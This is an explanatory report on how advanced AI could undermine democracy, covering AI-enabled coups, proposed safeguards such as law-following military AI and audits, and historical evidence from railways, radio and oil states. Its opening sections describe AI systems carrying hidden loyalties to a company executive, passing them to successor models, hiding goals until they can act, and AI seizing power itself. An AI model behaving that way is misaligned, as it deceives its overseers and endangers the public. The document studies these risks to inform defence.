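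Human refusal is a strong protection against coups partly because people decide separately. Suppose a president orders a hundred soldiers to close the parliament, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that they all obey is 0.6 percent. A hundred robots running the same software would probably all make the same decision, so if that software also had a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that they all obey would be about 95 percent. Real soldiers influence each other, so the actual difference is smaller. A few refusals might not stop the operation, but they would show other soldiers that the coup could fail.

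The same applies to civilian officials. An election official can refuse to change a count and tell a journalist about the request. The Forethought researchers are especially worried about automating institutions that exist to check the president, such as electoral commissions.

An AI that appears to serve the army or the government could also be secretly loyal to someone else, most likely a senior executive of the company that built it. A human conspiracy of that size would need many members, any of whom might expose it. But AI companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models, and a compromised model could pass its loyalty on to its successors with few people watching. Researchers have already trained demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them. The Forethought researchers consider such deception basic and easy to discover today, and they think a company's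 staff would notice the work needed to put it into a major model. They worry about a time when AI does that work and outside auditors have weaker tools than the company they audit.

Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems. Politicians who try to remove checks on their power usually face opponents who can plan, campaign and go to court as well as they can. If only the president's office had AI that was much better than any human strategist, its opponents would be at a serious disadvantage. As of late 2026, several companies have models of similar ability, which makes it hard for one company to get far ahead. Access is less equal within companies, because the leading ones have stronger, unreleased models.

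| What changes | Human check that disappears | Main safeguards proposed |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers obey one leader | Soldiers and officials who refuse illegal orders | AI that follows the law, and command divided among several people |
| AI is secretly loyal to someone | Members of a conspiracy, or colleagues, who might expose it | Independent audits and several suppliers |
| A few people have much stronger AI than everyone else | Opponents who can match their plans | Shared access for legislators, auditors and rival parties |

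More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely had even an attempt. The Forethought researchers still include mature democracies in their analysis because these countries' protection comes from soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If machines replaced those soldiers, the decades without a coup would no longer be good evidence that these democracies are safe.

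Executive takeovers are already a danger in democracies. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson pointed to Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. He thinks the American armed forces are so committed to the Constitution that they would be very unlikely to help a president seize power. Automating the military could therefore remove more protection in the United States than in a country whose army often intervenes in politics. He also isn't confident that American law would forbid a robot army that obeyed only the president, though he thinks such an army would clearly violate the intention of the Constitution.

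A coup in the United States could also matter more to other countries than a coup elsewhere, because the leading AI companies are American. The Forethought researchers think that whoever seized power in the country with the best AI might then dominate the rest of the world.

Making AI more obedient would not solve the problem. Much AI safety research tries to get AI systems to do what their operators intend, and a president planning a coup would want that too. Davidson thinks a president who knew his robots were unreliable would be unwise to give them control of an army. But one who wrongly believed they were loyal might still carry out the coup and later lose control to them.

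### Why losing parties accept defeat

A democracy also depends on politicians who would rather lose an election than break the rules. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, said in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that rival groups keep to the rules because each expects to do better that way than by breaking them. The losers expect the winners not to treat them too badly, and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that they also expect a chance to win power back. It helps if the generals stay out of politics and obey civilians.

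A president who narrowly loses an election might have an even chance of returning to office in four years and almost no chance of staying by force, because the army would refuse to help. If the army's machines would obey him, staying by force might look like the better option. A party that expected the next president to use such machines to stay in office for good would also have a reason to resist the handover, even if it would normally accept defeat.

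Shulman's remedy is to require AI in the police and armed forces to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers already must, and to resist illegal attempts to reprogram it. Otherwise a plotter could remove the rule against obeying illegal orders and repeat the order. Rival parties would examine the systems together, and a large supermajority would have to approve the rules the systems follow. Shulman compares this to the US Federal Election Commission, which has members from both parties because a commission drawn from only one would be a weak safeguard.

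Requiring a supermajority would stop a president with a bare majority from rewriting the machines' rules. But it would let a minority block any rules, and the machines might then enter service without any. The requirement would protect democracy only if the armed forces could not use the machines until the parties agreed. Machines that resist reprogramming would also be harder to correct if their rules turned out to be wrong.

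"Refuse illegal orders" is a clear instruction only when everyone agrees about the law. Shulman recalled that in several Latin American crises, the president and congress opposed each other, the supreme court was divided, and the army chose a side. Automated forces would face the same choice. They could defer to a court, but the Forethought researchers point out that a court whose rulings the machines always followed could stage a coup itself. A human army would probably ignore a ruling that gave the judges all the powers of government. The researchers recommend testing the machines on an enormous number of unusual and controversial cases before deployment, which would help but could not cover every crisis.

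Shulman also suggests holding elections more often if technology is changing extremely quickly, so that one government does not stay in office through an entire technological revolution. Wiblin thinks the UK Parliament could do this by a simple majority, while the United States would probably need a constitutional amendment.

### Safeguards and three objections

The Forethought researchers want AI companies to train their systems to refuse to help with coups, and to let independent auditors look for hidden loyalties. They also want security strong enough to stop even a chief executive from secretly altering a model. They want governments to make sure that no single person can command enough military AI to take over the country. More tentatively, they suggest forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on citizens at home and giving these weapons an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's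 judgement.

They also want companies to share their strongest systems more widely. They think AI that is good at political strategy should usually be available to the public, or at least to legislators from all parties. They consider AI that can design weapons too dangerous to share this way, and want several government bodies to supervise it instead. Keeping a dangerous system secret protects the public from terrorists, but it also leaves the system in the hands of a few people. The researchers therefore oppose merging all advanced AI development into one government project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. They accept that a single project might have better security and less reason to rush.

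A leader who wanted to seize power could try to remove these safeguards first. The researchers reply that many people would attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity arose, so a safeguard that a determined leader could defeat might still prevent a coup. They also expect other powerful people to defend the safeguards, since nobody knows in advance who will be able to take over. That seems right while power is still divided, but this defense gives less protection once one group is confident of winning.

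Advanced AI could make a corporate coup easier. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no case in which an arms manufacturer had used its weapons to seize power. He thinks this is partly because manufacturers need soldiers to operate the weapons, and partly because several companies would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would not need soldiers, and fewer companies would have to conspire if the market for the best AI shrank to one or two, as it might.

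Even several suppliers might not be enough to prevent a coup. Suppose three companies each provide a third of an army's robots, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of having a hidden loyalty in its systems. The chance that all three are compromised is only 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one is compromised is 27 percent. Compared with a single supplier, having three makes the country much safer if a coup needs the whole army, but makes a coup more likely if it needs only a third of the army while the rest stands aside.

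Davidson thinks a tenth of the forces could be enough if the other machines did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A rule telling military AI to stay out of political disputes could therefore help a plotter, even though it sounds cautious. Competition would work as a safeguard only if the uncompromised machines defended the lawful government and the suppliers were independent. If all three suppliers used the same AI model to design their robots, one hidden loyalty could spread to the entire army.

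Another objection is that armies adopt new technology slowly and would be careful with autonomous weapons. The Forethought researchers agree that armies would be cautious but expect them to become less so if a rival country is moving faster or a war is close. They also point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a plotter would not need a fully automated army. But those coups worked because other units stayed out of the way. In a partly automated army, human units could still fight back, and they might be more willing to fire on robots than on fellow soldiers. Slow adoption therefore provides protection and gives legislators time to write rules. It would provide less protection against a president who used AI to win elections and weaken the courts, because that does not require an automated army.

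A coup leader also has to keep power afterwards. In one Ghanaian case that Davidson described, people throughout society were so dissatisfied with military rule that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government. AI could make this kind of resistance less effective by replacing workers who went on strike or officials who resigned. However, running a country without its people's cooperation would take far more automation than capturing its capital. AI might therefore be able to help someone carry out a coup some years before it could replace the workers who run the power stations.

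Allies of a coup leader would also have good reason to hesitate. The Forethought researchers expect that a ruler with enough AI could eventually replace even his closest supporters. A general or executive who helped with the coup might therefore make himself unnecessary.

### Two ways out of the narrow corridor

A democracy could also lose the balance between state and society without a coup. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the narrow corridor, a state must be strong enough to keep order and protect people's rights, and society must be organised enough to restrain it. They call a state that crushes society a "despotic Leviathan" and one that is too weak to govern an "absent Leviathan". Staying in the corridor between the two takes constant effort because officials and citizens both keep trying to increase their power.

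Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. This is close to transformative AI but leaves out manual work. They point out that technology has upset the balance before, when factories made mass protest more powerful. Democracies adapted in the early twentieth century with social security and formal bargaining between unions and employers. AI might upset the balance again and could push a country in either direction.

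#### A state that sees and enforces everything

Many laws work tolerably well only because officials enforce them rarely or use their judgement. Drivers often roll through a stop sign when nobody else is at the intersection, and the police usually let it go. In 2022, US regulators had Tesla recall driving software that did the same thing. Bullock and colleagues use this as an early example of perfect enforcement. Regulators could see the software's behaviour in a way they cannot see human driving, so they held it to a standard that would seem draconian for people.

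Suppose a typical driver in a city breaks a minor traffic rule once a day, the fine is $100, and the police notice one offence in 10,000. The driver pays an average of $3.65 a year. If AI watched every traffic camera and caught every offence, the same driver would owe $36,500 a year, and the city would have to cut the fine to one cent to keep the average payment unchanged. The existing law would become ruinous without any new legislation, because the legislators who wrote it assumed that most offences would go unnoticed.

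Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit in perfect enforcement, which would expose bad laws and lead angry drivers to demand that politicians fix them. In a working democracy, fixes would probably come quickly for traffic fines, which affect nearly everyone. They might take much longer for rules on welfare claims or immigration, because the people affected have less influence.

The political danger is greater if the government keeps the records instead of fining everyone. The state could then prove that almost every adult had committed some offence. An official could prosecute a journalist or an opposition donor for something that thousands of others had done without being charged. The charge would be true, and the court could follow every procedure correctly. The Forethought researchers also warn about such selective enforcement, since governments already have many legal powers that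 they lack the staff to use.

Automation can unintentionally make enforcement uneven. According to Bullock and colleagues, the US tax agency audits people who claim a tax credit for low earners at a high rate, partly because their returns are simple enough for its software to check. Black single mothers have been affected especially badly. More capable AI might correct this by also examining the complicated returns of rich taxpayers, but that would depend on what the agency's leaders told it to look for.

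#### A state that private actors overwhelm

A state can also lose authority if citizens and companies adopt AI faster than it does. People could use AI to hide money in complicated structures, create false identities, or simply produce more activity than officials can follow. Bullock and colleagues expect billions of AI agents to act on behalf of their users, and warn that institutions could be overwhelmed unless they expand to keep up.

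Courts are a simple example, again with invented numbers. Suppose a small-claims court receives 1,000 cases a month and can decide 1,050. Then AI lets anyone prepare a convincing claim in a few minutes at almost no cost, and the court starts receiving 3,000 cases a month. Many of the new claims may be valid, from people who could never afford a lawyer. But the backlog grows by 1,950 cases a month. After a year it reaches 23,400, and a new claimant has to wait about 22 months for a decision.

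The court has become much less useful, even though nobody has defied it. A tenant whose landlord keeps a deposit can't wait two years. Large companies might offer same-day automated arbitration and require customers to accept it. Eventually, most disputes could go to private systems whose rules no legislature had approved. This would be a mild version of the absent Leviathan. In a more serious version, people might also buy security from private companies because the police could not keep up with automated fraud.

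The court could charge higher fees, but these would keep out poor people as well as frivolous claims. It could also use AI to decide cases, which might work well but would give whoever controlled the AI influence over thousands of judgments. A state that automates to avoid being overwhelmed may therefore end up with the tools of an all-seeing state. Bullock and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in important decisions and using technology that protects privacy. Both would help, although human review would limit how quickly the court could clear its backlog.

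Both problems could occur in the same country. A government might use AI to watch ordinary people closely and still be unable to understand or control a few large AI companies. This combination seems more likely in the United States than in China, because the most capable American systems belong to private companies. A measure of average state strength could miss this combination.

### Would closed countries become more stable than open ones?

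About twenty years ago, the political scientist Ian Bremmer proposed a simpler picture, a J-shaped curve that plots a country's stability against its openness. On this curve, closed autocracies are fairly stable and sit on the short left arm of the J. Partly open countries sit at the low point and are the most likely to break down in a crisis. Mature democracies are the most stable and sit high on the right. Singh's finding that coups are most common in countries between autocracy and democracy fits this shape.

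Bremmer argues in the Nepali Times that technology can change the shape of the J curve. The early internet helped citizens organise, which favoured open countries. Later, governments and large companies learned to collect huge amounts of data and influence what people see. He expects AI to make both very closed and very open societies more fragile at first, flattening the J into a shallow U. As the technology improves and fewer organisations control the best models, the curve could become a reversed J, with closed countries the most stable.

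In this scenario, China's ruling party would use AI to strengthen its surveillance. The United States would also become more centralised, as a small group of technology leaders gained influence over public life. Bremmer therefore doesn't treat the United States as a safe exception. He thinks the outcome would be better if decentralised open-source models became dominant, and cites Taiwanese engineers and activists who are building one on top of the Chinese model DeepSeek. As of late 2026, the best models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. This counts against the assumption that a few organisations will control all powerful AI, though running such models on a large scale still requires expensive computers.

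The J-curve is a sketch, and Bremmer gives no measurements for its future shape. But his argument does not require democracies to become weaker. If 1 percent of democracies turned into autocracies each year and 2 percent of autocracies turned into democracies, about two-thirds of countries would be democracies after many decades. If AI halved the rate at which autocracies democratised, the share would fall to half. Researchers can use data on past regimes to test whether surveillance helps autocracies survive.

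### How far scenarios can take us

The coup scenarios describe a coherent path to a seizure of power that doesn't depend on soldiers or voters suddenly changing their minds. They can also reveal bad safeguards, such as having machines stand aside in every constitutional crisis.

Scenario analyses cannot show how likely a coup is. Suppose a scenario has five steps: an army deploys autonomous weapons, one person gains control of enough of them, nobody discovers the plan, other forces stand aside, and the new ruler keeps power. If each step has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a 3 percent chance. At 80 percent per step, it has a 33 percent chance. Nobody has data that could distinguish between these estimates. Adding detail to a story can make it feel more convincing even though each extra condition makes it less likely. But there may be many paths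 to a coup, so the total risk could be higher than the risk from any one of them.

It is particularly hard to estimate whether a leader would try to seize power. Singh interviewed some coup participants for about six hours each and still could not establish their motives. Several convinced him they had acted because an elected leader had become less democratic, but he later learned they had considered a coup years earlier. Davidson told AXRP that he considers AI-enabled coups perhaps the second most important risk from AI, after AI taking power for itself. This is an informed judgement about what powerful people might do with an opportunity nobody has yet had.

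Legislators can check whether the conditions for these scenarios are developing without estimating how likely the scenarios are. They can find out whether any one official could command armed machines without a second person's approval, and who inside an AI company can use its strongest unreleased model without leaving a record.

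## Historical evidence on technology and forms of government

History shows how rulers responded to earlier technologies, whereas scenario writers have to guess how they would respond to a powerful new one. Railways, the telegraph, radio and oil each changed how much governments depended on their people, as did the much older skill of surveying land and recording the results.

### Rulers who could not see the harvest

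Many rulers had to consult councils long before modern elections. Ahmed and Stasavage (2020), in *Origins of Early Democracy*, argue that rulers accepted councils because they knew too little about what people produced. Without that knowledge, a ruler could lose revenue by taxing too little or provoke people to resist or leave by taxing too much.

Suppose a village harvests 100 sacks of grain in a good year and 60 in a bad one, and the villagers leave if they can't keep 50. A ruler who can't tell the years apart can safely demand only 10 sacks. If he knew which kind of year it was, he could take 50 in good years and 10 in bad ones, an average of 30 if both are equally common. The villagers know, but they have no reason to tell him the truth unless they get something in return, such as a say in how he uses the grain. Clerks who measured the fields could tell him without the villagers' help.

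Ahmed and Stasavage tested the idea on the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 societies that anthropologists have described in detail. They measured how much potential crop yield varied between neighbouring squares of land, because uneven yields would make output harder for a ruler to guess. About 60 percent of the societies had a council. According to figures in the *Origins of Early Democracy Appendix*, societies with twice the variation in yield were roughly 4 percentage points more likely to have one.

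That effect is modest and leaves most of the differences between societies unexplained. The relationship was clear in Mesoamerica and the Andes but absent in Africa. Still, councils can't have caused the quality of the soil, so reverse causation isn't a concern. Ahmed and Stasavage also looked at the crops that crossed the Atlantic after 1492 and found that councils were more common where the new crops had made potential yields more uneven.

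They also found that rulers could govern through a bureaucracy instead of with a council. If so, any technology that helps officials observe production weakens one of the oldest reasons for rulers to seek people's consent.

### Councils before clerks, or clerks before councils

The order in which a country acquired a strong bureaucracy and a representative assembly seems to have mattered a great deal. Stasavage (2020) argues in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* that a strong bureaucracy is dangerous to popular government mainly when it comes first. Chinese emperors had officials who could assess and tax farmland many centuries before any national assembly could have bargained with them. The early caliphs took over the tax administration of the Persian empire they had conquered, and older Arabian habits of consultation faded. Medieval English kings had few officials, so they called parliaments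 to get money. By the time England built a large tax service, after 1688, Parliament was strong enough to control it.

The United States also acquired its institutions in the favourable order, with elected assemblies before a large bureaucracy. Virginia had an elected assembly in 1619, and the federal government still had only a small civil service two centuries later. On this argument, AI that acted as a very capable bureaucracy would threaten American democracy less than it would threaten the prospects for democracy in a country that had never had an independent legislature.

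A few large civilisations can't prove a rule about the order in which institutions develop, since China and England differed in many other ways. *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea that bureaucracy replaces consent. The study scored 40 cases from 31 premodern societies on how autocratic they were, using written records and physical remains such as the council house in Athens and the throne rooms in the Maya city of Tikal. Societies that chose officials for their competence tended to be less autocratic than those whose officials were the ruler's relatives and allies.

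This is hard to reconcile with the finding that bureaucrats replaced councils. Perhaps rulers in small societies used clerks to avoid bargaining, while larger societies with shared government needed competent tax collectors. Either way, it matters who appoints the officials and whom they answer to, and the same would be true of AI systems that did their work.

Ahmed and Stasavage also stress that their theory implies no permanent effect from early councils, because rulers' information changes. They did find that countries whose earlier societies had councils now score about one point higher on a seven-point scale of limits on the executive. But modern borders poorly match those of the earlier societies, many of which no longer exist.

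Democracy spread in the nineteenth century, which the information theory alone doesn't explain. Mayshar, Moav and Neeman (2017), in *Geography, Transparency, and Institutions*, argue that the Industrial Revolution made production more visible and so raised states' capacity to tax, much as the spread of farming had in antiquity. According to the theory, that change alone should have made democracy retreat. Democracy probably spread because factories and armies also made ordinary people more necessary. AI could make production more visible while making people less necessary, a combination that industrialisation didn't produce.

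### Railways and the mass army

The growth of armies is the best-documented case of technology making rulers need more people. Before railways, a large army had to live off the land it crossed, so an army of a million men would soon have starved. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected data on the armed forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They compared 443 country-years of war before and after three dates: the French Revolution in 1789, the first major military use of railways in 1859, and the arrival of effective cruise missiles around 1970.

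Armies at war were about two million men larger after 1859. The share of the population in uniform rose by about two percentage points, to more than double the average of earlier centuries, and fell by a similar amount after 1970. The French Revolution, which historians often credit with inventing the nation in arms, made no clear difference across the thirteen countries, and Napoleon let wealthy men pay substitutes to serve in their place.

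Countries with more railway track had a larger share of their people in the military. Onorato and colleagues cite research showing that governments expecting war usually took control of existing railways instead of laying more track, which suggests that the link doesn't exist only because warlike governments built more railways. The result for missiles is weaker because great powers fought few wars after 1970.

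The study explains the size of armies, but not whether soldiers won the vote in return. Von Knebel points out that most European countries passed universal suffrage laws around major wars. The table compares the dates Onorato and colleagues give for universal conscription (conscription that the rich could not buy their way out of) with the dates when nearly all men could vote in national elections.

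| Country | Universal conscription | Vote for nearly all men |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia, later Germany | 1813 | 1871 |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 |
| France | 1905, and briefly in 1793–94 | 1848 |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 |
| United Kingdom | 1916 | 1918 |
| United States | 1917 | White men by the late 1840s, all men in law from 1870 |

Italy and Britain fit the theory well. Italy's 1912 law gave the vote to men who had completed military service, even if they were otherwise too young or too poorly educated to qualify. But four governments conscripted men for about forty to sixty years before letting nearly all of them vote, and France and the United States extended the vote first. In several of these countries, the vote also gave people little control over the government. German voters, for example, elected a parliament that could not dismiss the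 chancellor.

Rulers could reward soldiers in ways that did not require elections. In a paper summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), the economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that elites who needed mass armies provided public services, took less for themselves and taught people to identify with the nation. The Soviet Union and Communist China both raised enormous armies without elections that voters could use to remove the government.

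#### What happened when armies shrank

Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Their armies shrank, but neither country has since taken away the general right to vote, which suggests that people didn't keep it only because governments needed soldiers. The United States had lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, and didn't raise it again when the draft ended.

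This is good evidence that voting rights can outlast one of the conditions that helped produce them. It is weaker evidence that voting rights would last under full automation, because governments still needed these people as workers and taxpayers.

The end of mass armies may have affected what voters received more than whether they could vote. Onorato and colleagues note that the mass wars of the twentieth century coincided with a steep drop in the income share of the rich and with more progressive taxes. The top US federal income tax rate was 94 percent in 1944 and 70 percent when the draft ended, and it is 37 percent now. Globalisation, weaker unions and changing ideas about economics could each explain part of this fall, so the timing alone doesn't show that the end of the draft caused it.

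Black men in the United States won the vote after the Civil War, but most of those in the South later lost it. Around 180,000 Black men had served in the Union army, and the Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 barred states from denying the vote on grounds of race. The federal government stopped using troops to protect Black voters in the South in 1877. From 1890, southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to exclude most Black voters, and many Black southerners could not vote until the 1960s.

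Southern landowners depended on Black workers throughout this period, but that didn't protect those workers' right to vote once the federal government stopped enforcing it. This suggests that being economically needed is not enough for a group to keep its political rights. It also counts against treating the age of the US Constitution as proof that Americans' political rights are secure.

### Watching officials from Washington

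Railways also let governments supervise their own employees. In the early nineteenth century, a customs collector in a distant port could take bribes for years before anyone in Washington found out. Even the collector in New York took more than $1 million through embezzlement or bribes between 1829 and 1838. Presidents responded by appointing people they trusted, often friends of friends, and new presidents replaced them with their own friends.

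Mastrorocco and Teso (2026), in *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, studied the growth of the US federal workforce. They digitised 15,801 pages of staff lists from 1817 to 1905, leaving out the post office, soldiers and some smaller groups, and located the workplaces of most of the 304,441 people listed. The number of employees rose from 917 in 1817 to 5,856 in 1859 and 79,835 in 1905. Until 1859, only about 15 percent of counties had a federal employee.

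Mastrorocco and Teso then calculated how long it took to travel from each county to Washington in each decade. Railways also made counties richer, which could have attracted tax collectors by itself, so they compared counties with similar changes in local track and access to markets. For example, Adams and Medina counties in Ohio got no track between 1840 and 1860, and their access to markets improved equally. But distant new lines cut the travel time to Washington by 20 percent from Medina and only 4 percent from Adams in the 1840s. In the 1850s, the travel time from Adams fell more than the travel time from Medina.

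A one-standard-deviation reduction in travel time to Washington raised the chance of a federal presence by about 10 percentage points. If travel times had not fallen since 1820, about 400 fewer counties would have had a federal employee at the start of the twentieth century. Faster travel to New York, Chicago and six other large cities made no difference, which supports the view that the connection to the government mattered. In a 2023 version of the study, Mastrorocco and Teso also studied the spread of the telegraph between 1845 and 1852 and found that better communication with Washington had similar effects.

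Easier supervision changed who got federal jobs. The gains were concentrated in tax offices and among managers and clerks, whose work was hardest to check from a distance. Where travel was faster, fewer managers and clerks left their jobs, and fewer employees shared a surname with a colleague, a rough sign of family hiring. After the Civil War, Washington also employed more southerners in places it could reach quickly, apparently because it needed less personal trust in people it could inspect.

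For people who hope AI will strengthen weak states, this is the most encouraging historical result, because a technology for watching officials made the government larger, more stable and less dependent on personal connections. But the study measures how the government organised itself, not whether elections were fair or courts independent. Black southerners were losing the vote during the same decades. A president who can detect bribes more easily can also detect officials who quietly refuse improper orders, so the effect on democracy depends on which officials he punishes.

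AI might also reverse the growth in government staff. Nineteenth-century governments used better information to supervise more staff, because trains could carry inspectors but people still had to collect customs duties. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) applies the railway and telegraph findings to AI and concludes that cheaper monitoring could produce either much more detailed regulation or a government with far fewer employees. In the second case, the state would grow without adding officials who have their own careers and rules and might resist a president.

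### Radio in Weimar Germany

The effect of radio on German politics depended on who controlled it. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places that could receive radio with similar places that could not, using differences in availability that were close to random. After the democratic Weimar government introduced political news that favoured its own side, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in places with radio.

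Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and his party took control of broadcasting before the March election. In an earlier version of the study, Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues found that one month of Nazi radio cancelled the effect of the previous years' broadcasts. Radio later helped the party recruit members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

But Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had historically been strong, and backfired where it had been weak. A propagandist who could send each town a different message would avoid this problem, and AI makes doing so much cheaper than it was in 1933.

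Radio alone can't explain the end of German democracy. The Nazis won only about 44 percent of the vote in March 1933, even after taking over the broadcasts and arresting many opponents. Parliament then gave Hitler the power to make laws without it. But the Weimar government had built a centralised broadcasting system that its successor could take over in weeks. A democracy that builds a single AI system for public information or administration would take a similar risk, even if its current leaders behaved well.

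### Oil and the state that doesn't need its people's work

Oil-producing countries are the closest thing to a test of whether democracy can survive when the government doesn't need most people's work, because a small workforce, often largely foreign, can produce most of a government's income. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of farm products did not.

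Ross considered three explanations for why oil wealth might hinder democracy and found some evidence for each. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support. They can also pay for larger security forces. And their economies can grow without moving people into the skilled jobs that help them organise.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil states may differ from other states for reasons that long predate oil. Saudi Arabia was not a democracy before it found oil, so comparing it with Denmark is weak evidence of oil's effect. Using data going back to 1800, they tested whether each country became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and some results suggested that resources had helped democracy.

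This was a serious challenge to Ross, but comparing a country with its own past can miss cases where oil kept a dictatorship from becoming a democracy, because the country's democracy score would never fall. Haber and Menaldo tried to address this by comparing oil states with neighbours that lacked resources, though it is hard to say what Saudi Arabia would have become without oil.

In *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), Kevin Tsui studied oil's effect on democracy using the size of oil discoveries, which depends largely on geology. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, about what Iraq started with, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend after three decades.

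In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. Governments in many developing countries then took over their oil industries and received the money themselves. If this is right, a long-run analysis that treats 1920 and 1990 alike would hide the effect.

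Oil did less to free rulers from depending on taxpayers when it was privately owned. The profits of America's privately owned AI companies might therefore not free the US government from that dependence unless the government captured them.

David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Roberts Clark examined separately how dependence on natural resources affects autocracies and democracies, two questions that earlier researchers had often combined. Using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006, *The Political Resource Curse* (2014) found that dependence made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no noticeable effect on whether existing democracies survived. This is probably the best reading of the whole dispute. Oil seems to keep dictators in power, at least since the 1970s, but there is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies.

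The pattern may be much older than oil. Feinman and colleagues found that premodern rulers who relied on income from outside the general population, such as mines, slave estates or trade routes, tended to be more autocratic. The source of income accounted for about half the variation in how autocratic they scored, while population size accounted for about a tenth. The researchers coded the cases from their own expert knowledge. The correlation also doesn't show which came first, because rulers who were already autocratic may have seized these sources of income.

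#### Why Norway is different

Norway adopted a constitution in 1814, made its governments answer to parliament from 1884, and gave the vote to all men in 1898 and all women in 1913. When it found its first large oil field in 1969, it already had competitive parties, strong unions and an honest civil service, and voters could punish a government that wasted or stole the oil money. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait found large amounts of oil in 1938, when their ruling families faced no elected parliament that could claim it.

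Norwegian politicians also limited their own dependence on oil. The state puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad, and since 2001 governments have followed a rule to spend only about the fund's expected return each year, now set at 3 percent. Ordinary taxes still pay for most public spending. The rule is a political agreement that parliament could abandon, so it depends on continued support from voters and parties.

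Athens was already a young democracy when miners found a rich vein of silver in the 480s BC. Citizens discussed sharing out the money but voted to spend it on warships, each of which needed about 170 rowers. This made the city more dependent on its poorer citizens as rowers. Spending a similar windfall on automated weapons would reduce that kind of dependence.

Strong institutions don't always last, though. Venezuela's democracy dated from 1958, decades after its oil boom began. President Hugo Chávez outlasted the oil managers' strike of 2002 and dismissed about 18,000 employees. This gave him much freer use of the oil money, and he and his successor removed most of the remaining checks on the presidency.

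Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe compared American states in *Lessons from Strange Cases* (2008) and found that those more dependent on natural resources had less competitive politics. Oil could not turn Texas and Louisiana into dictatorships because they remained under the federal Constitution, but the federal government has no comparable authority above it.

Norway is a hopeful precedent for the United States because it had elections, parties and courts long before it found oil, just as the United States had them long before AI. But Norway's government still depended on its people, most of whom worked outside the oil industry, paid taxes and could strike. Norway's experience shows that a democracy can manage a windfall, but surviving after most people's work has lost its value would be harder.

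Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are closer to that situation. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents and do most of the work, but they have no political rights and can lose their permission to stay. Citizens receive generous benefits and have little say over the government. Neither country was a democracy before it produced oil, so we can't tell from them whether a democracy would end up the same way.

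### What carries over to AI

The data sets contain far fewer independent cases than observations. The 443 years of war come from thirteen countries that all adopted railways within a few decades and copied one another's armies. The Weimar Republic is a single case, and the surge in oil nationalisations happened once. If some other change in the 1970s, such as cheap loans from foreign banks, helped dictators, researchers could easily mistake its effect for that of oil.

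Most of the changes were also slow. Nearly sixty years passed between the first major use of railways in war and the extension of the vote to almost all British men. Parties and unions had time to form, and people who lost power under one arrangement could organise under the next. A transition to AI that took ten years would leave much less time for this. But a new government took control of German radio within weeks because the transmitters and listeners were already in place. Building AI systems and writing laws for them may take decades, but a new government could redirect a finished system almost immediately.

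Finally, none of these technologies replaced human judgement. Railways carried soldiers who could mutiny, as many did in Petrograd in 1917, bringing down the tsar. An order sent by telegraph still needed an official to carry it out.

In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving Algeria its independence. De Gaulle broadcast an order forbidding soldiers to obey them. Thousands of conscripts heard it on portable radios, many refused to cooperate with the plotters, and the coup collapsed within days. The broadcast mattered because the generals needed the cooperation of conscripts who could decide whom to obey.

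## Statistical evidence on digital surveillance and the survival of autocracies

The radios on which French conscripts heard de Gaulle in 1961 could only receive. A phone also gives the authorities a record of where its owner goes and whom he calls, and a camera with facial recognition can identify him in a crowd. Researchers have tested whether such tools help autocracies survive. Most of the available statistics end around 2020, so they cover facial recognition and internet controls but not language models.

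### Do autocracies that use more digital repression last longer?

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, studied dictatorships from 2001 to 2017. They used experts' ratings from a V-Dem data set of how far each government censored, monitored and shut down social media, filtered the internet, shut down the whole internet, and ran its own social media platforms. Governments that did one of these things tended to do the others, so the researchers combined the six ratings into a single index.

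The index is only partly a measure of AI, because a government can score high without advanced technology. Eritrea and Tajikistan scored higher than their technical capacity would suggest, since switching off the internet takes little skill.

Protest matters more to dictators than it once did. Coups brought down about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only 9 percent of those that fell between 2001 and 2017. The share that fell to protests rose from 16 to 23 percent.

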